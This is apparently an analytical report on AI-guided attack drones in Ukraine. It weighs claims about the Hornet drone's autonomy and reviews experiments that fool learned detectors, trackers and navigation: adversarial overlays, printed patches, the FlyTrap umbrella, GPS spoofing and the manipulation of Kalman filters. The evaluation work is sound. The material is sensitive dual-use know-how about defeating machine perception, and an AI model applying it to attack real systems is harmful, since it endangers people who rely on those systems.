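CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers reuse open-source software and existing computer-vision models to save time and money, especially on drones they expect to lose. How much this helps an enemy depends on what the engineers reuse. An open-source framework provides tools for building and running neural networks, and an enemy learns little from knowing which one a developer uses. A pretrained model comes with its structure and parameters, so an enemy who identifies it can download the same starting point as the developer.

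The developer then retrains the model, often on footage that the enemy does not have. The enemy can still photograph the vehicles in that footage from any angle, because they are its own. ZIR's developers used open-source data, some of which an opponent could also collect. Such an attacker falls between the white-box and black-box cases, knowing roughly what kind of network it faces and what the network was trained on, but not the final parameters, the confidence threshold or the tracker that takes over after detection.

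The defence ministry's developers train separate models for footage from different drones, so an enemy may face many networks instead of one. But if the networks all start from the same public model, they may share some of its weaknesses.

Captured drones could supply the missing details. Bondar reports that an adversary can copy the hardware within weeks, but the encrypted software takes much longer. VGI-9 needs a PIN code before each mission, so an enemy who captures one without the code cannot use its targeting functions, which should make it harder to test disguises on it. Russian forces have taken a Hornet apart but do not have the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*.

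Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, has since told the state news agency TASS that his engineers broke into the Hornet's software, made it fly simulated missions and gained access to its data libraries, according to Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*. If this is true, Russia could prepare white-box attacks against the versions it has copied. However, this is one engineer's account, and he has an interest in appearing to have beaten the drone.

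### Can the Hornet choose its own targets?

The Hornet is a polystyrene drone with a two-metre wingspan and a reported price of $6,000. Ukraine uses it against Russian supply trucks more than 100 km behind the front. Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, which The Insider's *General AI* (2026) identifies as the former Swift Beat, makes the drone. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) notes that the company does not disclose even the drone's general specifications.

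Several sources describe the Hornet as acting on its own. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Hornet Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* makes the claim in its headline. Barros told France 24 that the drone can select a target independently and recognise a Russian truck without a connection to its pilot, but added that the precise role of AI remains unclear. Kuzyakin went further in June 2026, writing that the drone can decide to strike without an operator and that this breaches American law, according to Gazeta.ru's *В России рассказали об использовании ВСУ американских дронов, устойчивых к средствам РЭБ*.

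By contrast, the Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike and is "firmly in control". There is some evidence that an operator could have the communications link needed to do this far behind the front. Russian bloggers describe a radio link for controlling the Hornet remotely. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the Azov Corps says his unit has fitted Starlink satellite terminals to its fixed-wing attack drones, though he does not single out the Hornet. This evidence does not show that a human approves every strike.

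The two sides' claims may be compatible. The software may be able to attack alone while Ukraine's rules forbid crews from letting it. "Authorise" could mean approving each truck, or approving a stretch of road and a type of target before launch and letting the drone choose the truck. Some writers who say the Hornet "selects" targets may mean only that it marks them for the operator.

The drone would depend heavily on learned perception under any of these arrangements. RFE/RL notes that one operator might supervise several Hornets at once. That operator could not study every road on every screen, so the software would largely determine which vehicles get a closer look. Human approval still protects against some false positives, because an operator who sees a bus inside the red square can refuse the strike.

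There may also be little time to correct a mistake. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym*, which draws on Russian analyses of wreckage, describes a drone that locks on to its target at half a kilometre and attacks at 200 km/h. At that speed, an operator who approved the target at lock-on would have nine seconds to notice an error and break off the attack, provided the link still worked.

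By October, Kuzyakin was giving a different account. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports his view that the drone has preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, not "smart AI". This description does not rule out learned perception, because a detector whose parameters the developer fixed before the flight is also a preset algorithm for object recognition.

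Another Russian commentator, Yuri Knutov, claims in Mail.ru's *Кнутов раскрыл секрет дронов ВСУ с искусственным интеллектом* that the Hornet's memory holds images of buses, ambulances and civilians, and that the drone attacks them when its battery runs low. His only support is his statement that Russian forces landed a Hornet and studied it. Even if the drone does store such categories, that would not prove that it attacks them. ZIR's software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. A developer needs labelled examples of civilian vehicles to teach a network to tell them from military ones, so an "ambulance" category could be there to prevent attacks on ambulances.

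### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to conceal

Autonomy is a selling point for military drones. Lozhkin's opinion blog post *Hornet, Merops и Bumblbee* reports a $500 million Pentagon deal for Schmidt's drones and attributes their popularity mainly to their combat record. The armed forces that supply that record also want the technology to attract support. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that the country risked defeat unless it fielded AI-powered drones in large numbers. Praise from users still has some value as evidence. A reporter from NV spent several days with a Hornet crew, and commanders credited the drone with up to ten times as many successful strikes in some areas. Success on that scale would be hard to invent entirely, but it does not show what the software contributed.

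Claims of autonomy can also deter. If Russia thinks Ukrainian drones might keep attacking after losing contact, it has to prepare to do more than jam them, whether or not the drones have that ability. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal. The Institute for the Study of War judged in 2025 that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. Both could be true, since a single operation needs few drones.

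Russia has reasons both to emphasize the Hornet's autonomy and to play it down. Claiming that the drone selects its own targets makes its American supplier look lawless, and Kuzyakin alleged in June that the company had joined an Estonian holding company to escape US courts. Dismissing the drone as simple automation, as he did in October, reassures the people it is used against.

Developers often have good reason for secrecy. Naming the public model inside a drone helps the enemy, and publishing its failures shows which disguises work. Brave1 would not discuss details of its response to Russian camouflage. Developers also have a legal motive, because admitting that software selects the targets could bring a drone under rules written for autonomous weapons, and human approval is easier to defend in public than a detector with an unknown error rate.

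Published success rates are more likely to be too high than too low, because sellers and users have reason to publicise hits and hardly anyone has reason to publicise errors. A maker's silence about neural networks is very weak evidence about whether its drone contains any.

### Figures that nobody has published

No public source gives how often any of the attack drones in the table fails to detect military vehicles in combat, or how often it marks civilian vehicles as targets. There is also no public figure for how often operators reject a target the software proposes, which would show how much protection human approval gives in practice.

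It is also not publicly known how many drones share one model. For Underdog, NORDA's total of 50,000 modules is only an upper limit, because the company had reached the fifth version of its software by the summer of 2025 and has not said how many modules run each version. Dir.bg's *Военните AI дронове на Ерик Шмид постигат 70% успеваемост в Украйна*, a summary of the Times investigation, counts more than 80,000 AI-enhanced systems in the war, but these come from several makers. Without a breakdown by model, outsiders cannot estimate how many drones one successful disguise would affect.

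Makers do not disclose what a drone does if its tracker loses the target after the radio link has failed. It could fly on to the last known position, crash, circle or look for another target. The last option is probably the most dangerous for bystanders.

Published hit rates do not fill these gaps. Dir.bg reports a direct-hit rate above 70 percent for the Bumblebee. A Russian Telegram channel cited by Modern Ghana reports a success rate above 80 percent for the Hornet, notably from the side under attack. Neither figure comes with the number of flights or a breakdown of failures into jamming, gunfire, mechanical faults and errors of perception. It is also unclear what counts as a success, so the figures may include hits on convincing decoys.

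## Experiments on learned detection and tracking

Nobody publishes perception error rates for fielded attack drones, so the best public measurements come from experiments that try to induce errors in publicly available detectors and drones. The easiest experiments alter the image after the camera has captured it. Printing a pattern that works through a real camera is harder, and continuing to cause errors as a drone moves in response to its camera images is harder still. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous these attacks are comes from comparing results from different kinds of tests.

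### A faint overlay on images of military vehicles

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) describes an attack by TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, on a detector of military vehicles. The team trained YOLOv3, an older relative of the YOLOv8 detector in use in Ukraine, to find vehicles in a public collection of videos made for research on target recognition. The videos show nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a pickup truck and an SUV, driving in circles 1 to 4.5 km from the cameras. Ordinary cameras filmed them by day, and infrared cameras filmed them by day and night.

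They then computed a single overlay for all the frames, meant to make the detector report no objects. The procedure adjusts the overlay in small steps until the detector's output is nearly empty. Because the same overlay has to work on every image, it can't depend on the details of any one scene. It is faint enough that an untrained viewer would hardly notice it.

The team prepared the overlay on images of only two vehicles, the BMP-2 and the SUV, and tested it on the other seven.

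| Camera | mAP without overlay | mAP with overlay | Average loss per vehicle | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 62% | 2% | 97% | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 63% | 8% | 87% | 89% |
| Visible light, day | 70% | 19% | 75% | 78% |

The paper's headline result, a median loss above 95 percent on vehicles not used to prepare the attack, therefore holds only for infrared images taken by day. The abstract gives the same figure for a test in which the team prepared the overlay at 1.5 km and applied it at seven other distances, but the detailed results show a median loss of about 90 percent. They also include a loss of 100 percent at 4.5 km, where the detector had scored only 10 percent before the attack. Still, the effect was real, since random noise of the same strength lowered the score by less than 1 percent.

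A detector can still find many of the vehicles after a large fall in mAP. In a trial with a fainter overlay, mAP fell from 59 to 16 percent, but the detector found 37 percent of the vehicles, compared with 70 percent without the overlay. At the overlay strength the team finally chose, the detector found 4 percent.

The main limit of the attack is that the overlay is hard to deliver. It covers the whole image, including sky and ground, so it couldn't be painted on a tank. The attacker needs the model's parameters to compute it, and then access to the camera or its data stream to apply it. Van Lier and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to get through the layered security of a military system, but that the consequences could be severe if one did. They add that operators might become suspicious if a detector suddenly reported nothing, not even ordinary cars. They don't know how well the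 overlay would work against newer detectors or in rain or haze. Their experiment is best read as a measure of how badly a detector can fail when an attacker controls its input.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the model

Two years earlier RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, had examined what an enemy without that kind of control could do. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) first tested how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks, and it labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times, varying how much information the attacker had.

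| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The network's structure and all its parameters | 8% |
| Its structure and its training data | 10% |
| Its structure only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Without the parameters, the attacker had to transfer the attack from a substitute network. Even the attacker who knew nothing reduced the network's accuracy to a little above the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes. When the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

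Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to keep parameters and training data secret. That protection looks weak in their results, where all the secrecy combined raised accuracy under attack by only 10 points. They concede that the advantage was minor in this case, and suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 may be so alike that almost any substitute network resembles the original. The attacker in their experiment could also change every pixel of every picture, which would not be possible with a truck on a road.

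The researchers tried keeping spare models and swapping one in after a model's parameters were stolen. The spares have to be independent, so each can use only part of the training data, which makes it weaker. Under the same attack, three models that were each trained on a third of the data were right 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the model trained on all of it. For a developer with as little data as the Ukrainian firms in the CSIS study, splitting it would probably hurt the developer more than the attacker.

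The Dutch results suggest that the attacker's knowledge can matter far more than this. An overlay prepared for one kind of recording, such as infrared by day, lost most of its effect on the others, where it reduced mAP by 2 to 42 percent. Overlays made for the right kind had reduced it by 75 to 97 percent on average. The success of a transferred attack seems to depend heavily on how closely the attacker's stand-in resembles the real sensor and model, so an enemy who has captured the drone's camera is in a much better position than one who has to guess.

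### Printed patches on a Jeep

In RAND's next experiment, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Three detectors, each trained on its own set of overhead images, then searched the footage for the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues again computed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which favoured the attacker.

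In computer tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero for all three detectors. In the field, they worked only while the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the detectors found the Jeep as if the patches weren't there.

Even below 100 feet, in the examples that the team shows, the patches only made the detectors report one Jeep as two separate objects. mAP counts that as an error because neither box fits the vehicle, but it is less useful than hiding the Jeep, since a munition that steered for either box would probably still hit it. The study gives no success rates for the printed patches, so we can't tell how often even this happened.

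The comparison also does not isolate the effect of printing, because the field test changed the vehicle and the landscape as well. For the digital test, the team pasted patches into the same image collections that the detectors were trained on. None of these collections had a category for Jeeps, two consisted of satellite images of towns and cities, and one detector often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. Some of the drop between the digital test and the desert test may come from the unfamiliar scene.

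The 100-foot limit isn't general either, because it depends on how many pixels the pattern fills. If each pixel covers g metres of ground, a patch s metres wide spans s/g pixels, and detail smaller than a pixel blurs away. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) builds this resolution limit into its method. With its example values, a decal 2 metres wide seen at 5.6 centimetres per pixel spans only about 36 pixels. Doubling the height halves that number, and doubling the camera's zoom restores it. A larger patch or a sharper camera would have raised RAND's limit.

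### Later tests of printed patterns

Some evidence suggests that patches also have an effect at greater heights. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results for cars with printed patches, filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. At 40 metres, the better of two patch layouts reduced a detector's average confidence in the car to between 20 and 34 percent of its level without the patch. At 60 metres the results were erratic, with 21 percent of the original confidence left in one test and 75 percent in another. Their table of physical results cites an earlier study, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

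Reducing a detector's confidence in a target causes a miss only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.23 if its confidence fell to a quarter of its usual value. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss the car. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would allow the detector to report it, but would also produce more false positives.

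In the same paper's digital experiments, the headline drop in mAP overstates the effect of the computed patterns. Computed patches cut mAP from 56 percent to between 4 and 11 percent, but patches with a random pattern also cut it to between 20 and 40 percent. In one layout, the computed patch lowered mAP by 50 points and the random one by 36. Much of the damage therefore came from putting any large object in the picture. The layouts also ranked differently in the digital and street tests. The one that suppressed confidence most in the digital test did worse in the street, so an army that relied on simulation would have chosen the wrong layout.

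Shrestha and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing every computed decal with a control decal of the same size. In simulated overhead images, the computed pattern raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control against any of four detectors. It did better against some networks that label each pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. The team detected no effect when they photographed printed decals, but their test could rule out only success rates above 13.3 percent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent. The printed decals may therefore have worked as well as the simulated ones.

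A study that doesn't also test plain patches of the same size can't show whether a detector was affected by the pattern or just by having part of the object covered. RAND's filming "without patches" shows how the detectors responded to a bare Jeep, but not how they would have responded to a Jeep covered with plain boards of the same size.

### Radar reflectors and retraining

RAND also tested radar, which an enemy can't fool with paint. *Synthetic aperture radar* combines many echoes from a moving aircraft into one image. It works at night and through vegetation. People need special training to read the images, so using a neural network to read them is appealing.

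Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on images of ten types of military vehicle, pasted into larger radar scenes, and it reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 57 percent. They then simulated small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots. Placing the reflectors on the vehicles lowered mAP to 32 percent, while scattering them at random left it at 57 percent. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, mAP rose to 56 percent.

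They conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide, because a single update to the detector defeats them and the bright spots attract attention until then. The retrained detector's recovery is impressive, but it was tested only against the kind of reflector it had just learned about. The team did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could cover a vehicle completely, or a second trick after the detector had adapted to the first. The experiments used no real reflectors or radar.

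Retraining also can't begin until someone notices the problem. The RAND team estimates that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours, but that the time needed to discover the attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck and spot checks. The team acknowledges that attacks that cause false negatives are the hardest to discover, since they are designed so that nobody sees anything.

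Their other proposal is to use several detectors for different image sizes and combine the answers. The Jeep flights suggest that a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them, but the team never tested combining detectors this way. It could also increase false positives. Suppose the system reports a vehicle whenever any one of five detectors does, and each wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles. If the errors don't overlap, the system wrongly flags 10 percent. Requiring a majority would reduce the false positives, but then a patch would need to fool only three detectors instead of all five.

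### How far RAND's conclusion reaches

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. They argue that such attacks require too much knowledge and are too hard to deploy, and that an enemy often has cheaper, more effective methods that involve no adversarial computation.

The evidence supports the study's conclusions about printed patches seen from a distance, but its claim about cheaper methods has less support. The study never compares a patch with a net, a tarpaulin or smoke. Its only direct comparison between computed and crude attacks used software that identifies speakers by voice. The software was right 82 percent of the time on clean recordings, 70 percent under a computed attack, 56 percent with added static and 32 percent with another crude change. But other researchers had designed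 the computed attack to fool software that transcribes speech, so the test put it at a disadvantage. The general claim may well be right, and attackers' preference for simple tricks in civilian life also suggests this, but the study has no measurements to support it for images.

The study also left out decoys, because it lacked time and resources and its sponsor preferred to concentrate on hiding. This omission matters because a patch works only if the camera can resolve it, so it fails at a distance, while a full-size decoy only has to look like a vehicle, which it can do at any distance where a real vehicle is recognizable. RAND's scenario does mention that a flood of false positives could overwhelm the people who check them. The finding of "less risk" therefore applies to attempts to hide vehicles, but not to the use of decoys.

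Distance also affects how practical a patch is. RAND considered a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet, up to 250 km from its target, and estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. Attack drones fly all the way to their targets, so patches may be more effective against them.

Timing weakens that argument. A drone at 200 km/h, the reported attack speed of the Hornet, covers the last 30 metres in about half a second. If a patch works only inside that range, the drone has found and locked on to the vehicle long before. A sharper camera increases both the range at which the patch works and the range at which the detector can recognise the vehicle. The patch therefore prevents detection only if it is large enough for the camera to resolve by the time the vehicle is recognisable. A patch has a far better chance against a slow quadcopter hovering low over a tree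 line.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

In a RAND report, Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch succeeded in 99 percent of video frames, the detector would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to follow it. The arithmetic is correct for video at 30 frames per second. They state in a note that the calculation assumes errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

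The patch's results in successive frames are almost certainly correlated. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical and contain the same patch, so a network that computes the wrong answer for one will probably do the same for the other. The next table shows how much this correlation matters, assuming that a drone watches a vehicle for 10 seconds and that the patch succeeds in 99 percent of frames.

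| Illustrative assumption | Chance of at least one detection in 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 95% |
| Each outcome lasts for one second | 10% |
| One outcome lasts for all 10 seconds | 1% |

In all three cases, the detector succeeds in an average of one frame out of 100 over the long run. But when frames are correlated, the successes are clustered, and most vehicles pass undetected between clusters.

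*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a small civilian experiment with real video. Researchers filmed from a car as it drove at about 7 km/h towards a person holding a printed sheet, from 20 metres away until it reached them. The detector recognised the person with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank but, according to the paper, failed completely when it showed the patch. The drive would take about 10 seconds, or some 300 frames. If the patch had worked independently on 99 percent of them, the chance of no detection at all would have been about 5 percent. One slow drive proves little, and the patch may simply have succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, but the detector didn't make the occasional detections that RAND's calculation relies on.

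An aircraft that circles at changing heights and angles gets new views, so the assumption is less wrong for RAND's scenario than for a drone diving straight at a truck. Isolated detections help only if the software uses them. The RAND study describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so despite many detections it had no usable track and never determined that she was crossing its path.

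### FlyTrap and the drones that flew too close

A tracker has a narrower task than a detector because someone has already selected the object it follows. In *FlyTrap* (2025), Xie, Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, attacked trackers in drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella with a computed pattern and points it at the drone.

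The attack exploits the way such drones judge distance. The tracker draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The pattern makes the tracker draw a smaller box inside the umbrella, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were moving away. If the box has half its proper width, the drone stops at half the distance, 6 metres instead of 12. Each movement changes the next picture, which engineers call a *closed loop*, so the pattern has to keep working throughout the approach. Neither the Dutch nor the RAND experiments had a closed loop.

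The paper's introduction reports a success rate of 100 percent with full knowledge of the tracker. In those trials, an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it, for safety, and moved it towards the umbrella until the box was back to its original size. The trials started at seven distances from 6 to 12 metres, and the team counted a final distance of 9 metres or less as close enough to capture the drone with a net gun, so some trials began within the range that counted as success. A stricter test counted only crashes, defined as a final distance of half a metre or less. Two of the six patterns achieved this every time and the other four never did. The trials used the same person and location that the team had used to prepare the patterns.

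The flights with commercial drones are better evidence, although their success rates are lower. The team had no access to the drones' software, and each drone made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Pulled within 9 m | Pulled within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
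| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

The Mini 4 Pro never crashed. Xie and colleagues suspect that it checks the state of its tracker in ways that the two lighter models don't. Ten flights per drone is a small sample, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 percent. But the team ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. None of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, and a computed umbrella with a very similar mix of colours had no effect either.

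Only one of the team's umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Their digital tests suggest that it succeeded because its pattern worked better on trackers other than the one for which they had computed it. They scored each pattern by how often it produced a confident, much smaller box inside the umbrella, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of success. The main version scored 54 percent on its own tracker and 4 percent on others. The successful umbrella used a version that pulled the drone in less persistently, which scored 34 percent on its own tracker and 13 percent on others. Not knowing the tracker thus removed nearly all of the main version's effect, whereas in CIFAR-10 an uninformed attacker did almost as well as an informed one.

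The attack has other limits. The main version's score fell to 34 percent when both the person and the place were new. The team designed the attack for distances up to 20 metres, which is about as far as consumer drones of this kind follow people. In filmed tests, some patterns still worked at 30 or 40 metres. The person holding the umbrella has to notice the drone and keep the umbrella pointed at it, and the effect weakens as the umbrella turns away.

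These were consumer products that follow people for video, so the table doesn't show a success rate against weapons. An attack drone is supposed to reach its target, and if its tracker shrank the box to a spot on the umbrella, the drone would fly into the umbrella and the person behind it. FlyTrap would be more useful militarily against a scout drone that has to keep its distance. To protect someone from a munition, a pattern would have to move the tracker's box to something else, which FlyTrap didn't attempt.

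This result is relevant to weapons because the pattern misled the trackers in real products, through their own cameras, for long enough to steer the products. RAND's expectation that a brief success will soon expose the vehicle does not hold for a tracker that stays locked on to the wrong object. Drones that navigate by camera have a related weakness in their position estimates, but measuring it requires different experiments.

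### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | What the attacker changed | Distance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Lier and colleagues | Every stored image, by computer | 1–4.5 km | Detector of military vehicles lost 75–97% of its mAP |
| Zhang and colleagues, Jeep | Printed patches | Up to 120 m | No effect above about 30 m |
| Xie and colleagues, commercial drones | Printed umbrella | 2–12 m | One drone drawn closer, two others crashed, in 60–80% of flights |

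Distance explains much of the disagreement between the studies. The Dutch overlay worked at 4.5 km because it was added to the images digitally, so no camera had to capture it. Attacks that use a physical object have a range of only tens of metres. The two American studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because RAND found its only effect below 30 metres and all of FlyTrap's flights took place below 15 metres.

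The attackers also had different goals. Hiding a vehicle means suppressing every box that a detector might draw around it, in every frame, from whatever direction the aircraft approaches. FlyTrap only had to shift one box that the tracker would draw anyway, on a drone directly facing the pattern. Trackers are designed to allow for changes in a target's size and appearance, which gives an attacker some room to alter the box.

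The three studies also measure success differently. Their results include a 97 percent loss of mAP, a Jeep that shows up as two objects and a drone that comes 3 metres closer, which can't be compared directly. None of the studies reports how many otherwise successful attacks would fail because the vehicle was protected, which is what a commander would want to know. Measuring that would take repeated flights from first detection to impact, with a current detector and a plain control pattern of the same size.

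Research on military imagery has moved from conspicuous patches towards patterns that could pass as camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to compute patterns from a fixed set of colours, because many earlier designs stood out or needed colours that are hard to produce in paint and cloth. The paper presents the patterns as a red-team tool for defence organisations to test their own detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) applies a similar idea to clothing meant to hide soldiers from both human observers and the software of reconnaissance drones, and claims significantly lower detection rates on several detectors.

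If such patterns work outdoors, they will be harder to counter than the Jeep's patches. A human analyst can see from a bright patch that something is there, and a developer can retrain the detector on pictures of it. If a pattern also blends into the background, retraining can undo only the part of the detection loss caused by the computed design.

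## Experiments on learned navigation and state estimation

Satellite positioning is hard to replace because it works in all weather and its error does not grow with the distance flown. When an enemy jams it, a drone must rely on its other sensors. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so they can't be jammed, but their small errors build up, as do those of visual odometry. A heading error of one degree puts a drone 1.7 km off its path after 100 km. Terrain matching, which compares the view with stored images, can correct that drift, but a false match can move the estimated position to the wrong place in a single step.

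Trained networks can perform both visual odometry and terrain matching. To mislead them, an enemy has to change what the camera records, and behind his own lines he controls the ground the drone flies over.

### Forged satellite signals over White Sands

On 19 June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team from the University of Texas took control of a civilian drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was a Hornet Mini (unrelated to the Hornet attack drone in Ukraine). According to the website of the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, it was hovering at about 60 feet (18 metres) and using satellite positioning to stay in place. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys explain that a radio signal from half a mile away made the receiver compute that the drone was rising straight up, so the drone descended. The transmitter cost about $1,000, but its software had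 taken four years to develop.

Accounts of the distance differ. *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, which the researchers wrote for Scientific American, gives half a kilometre, while the laboratory's website gives one kilometre. Two years later, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues published a journal article on the subject, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014).

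The University of Texas at Austin's 2012 statement *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the team's trial on a Hornet Mini as the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can take over a drone. Iran had claimed to have brought down an American surveillance drone this way in 2011, but nobody had proved it, and the Texas trial doesn't prove it either. Civilian GPS signals are much easier to forge than military ones because they are unencrypted and carry no proof of their origin. An attack drone with a civilian receiver would have the same weakness as the Hornet Mini.

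### How a filter weighs a measurement

Drones usually combine their measurements with a *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in the early 1960s and engineers used to track the Apollo spacecraft. The filter repeatedly predicts the drone's position from the previous estimate and the expected movement, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement.

For position along a single line, let P be the variance of the prediction, meaning its expected squared error, and R the variance of the measurement. The filter computes a *gain*:

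K = P / (P + R)

The filter then moves the estimate a fraction K of the way from the prediction to the measurement. K is close to 1 when the measurement is much more precise than the prediction, and close to 0 when it is much less precise.

Many systems add a check that discards implausible measurements. The difference between measurement and prediction has an expected variance of P + R, where P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement error. If the errors are normally distributed, 95 percent of genuine measurements fall within 1.96 × √(P + R) of the prediction, and a 95 percent check rejects anything further away.

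Suppose the prediction is exactly right, but the filter assigns it a variance of P = 4 square metres, which means a typical error of 2 metres. The camera's typical error is also 2 metres, so R = 4 square metres. An enemy then causes a false measurement. The table also shows what happens if a network wrongly reports R = 1 square metre.

| Reported R | Rejection limit | Gain K | Effect of a 20-metre error | Effect of a 4-metre error |
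|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m² | 5.5 m | 0.5 | Rejected | Estimate moves 2 m |
| 1 m² | 4.4 m | 0.8 | Rejected | Estimate moves 3.2 m |

The false measurement is the same 4 metres in both rows, but misplaced confidence in it makes the resulting error 60 percent larger. That confidence also hides the error, because the variance the filter calculates after the correction is (1 − K) × P. The filter's stated typical error falls to 1.4 metres in the first row and 0.9 metres in the second, where the estimate is actually wrong by 3.2 metres.

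The check is good at stopping one large error but much worse at stopping a series of small ones. If the variance returns to 4 before each measurement and every measurement is 4 metres ahead of the latest prediction, ten measurements move the estimate by 20 metres. A single error of that size would have failed the check. The series is harder for an enemy to produce than a single error, because the false measurements have to follow the filter's estimate as it moves.

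The check also weakens when a drone has flown a long way without a position fix. If P grows to 100 square metres and R is still 4, the rejection limit widens to 20 metres and K rises to 0.96. A terrain match with a 15-metre error then passes and moves the estimate by 14.4 metres. A drone is therefore most exposed to a false match after a long stretch of jamming, which is also when its position estimate most needs correcting.

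### Where learning enters the filter

In the simplest arrangement, a network turns camera images into a measurement of movement or position, and a conventional filter uses it to estimate the state. The filter's check still works, provided R describes the network's errors realistically.

A network can also supply R, which is useful because a camera is less accurate in fog or darkness and a fixed R can't reflect that. This also gives an attacker a second target. If a deception makes the network output too small an R, a false measurement has more effect, as in the table. If it makes R too large, the filter ignores good measurements and continues on its old prediction.

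*KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) goes further by keeping the filter's two steps but replacing the formula for the gain, K, with a small recurrent network, which retains information from earlier inputs. Developers train the network on recorded measurements for which they know the true positions. The filter then needs no figures for the noise, which are often unknown in practice. In tests on synthetic data and recorded data for locating a vehicle, KalmanNet outperformed standard filters whose model of the motion was inaccurate.

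Those tests cover unknown noise and inaccurate models, but not an opponent. A learned gain also complicates the usual rejection check. A conventional filter already computes P + R to find K, so the check takes almost no extra computation. KalmanNet doesn't need P + R, so a designer who wanted the check would have to obtain P + R another way.

### Patches against visual odometry

In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (2022), Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues at the Technion in Israel tested what happens when a network mismeasures motion. They had full knowledge of the network they attacked, TartanVO, which is public and estimates camera motion from pairs of frames. In a simulated city, they put a computed pattern on the side of a building, like a large advertising board, and a simulated drone flew towards it from about 50 metres away.

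They also filmed short flights by a small DJI Tello drone in an indoor arena, where a motion-capture system recorded its true path. The team appears to have added the patch to the recorded frames digitally, so the drone never flew in response to it. The table shows the error as a share of the distance travelled. The figures without a patch are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| Test | Distance | Error without patch | Error with patch |
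|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new starting points | 10 m | 26% | 61% |
| Simulation, drone steering by its own estimates | 45 m | 63% | 71% |
| Indoor recordings, new flights | about 1.6 m | 15% | 19% |

The experiment in the middle row is the closest to real navigation, because each error changed where the drone flew next. The patch made little difference there. After flying 45 metres, the simulated drone was about 32 metres off with the patch and more than 28 metres off without it, so the odometry would be useless even without an attack. In the indoor recordings, the patch added 6 or 7 centimetres of error.

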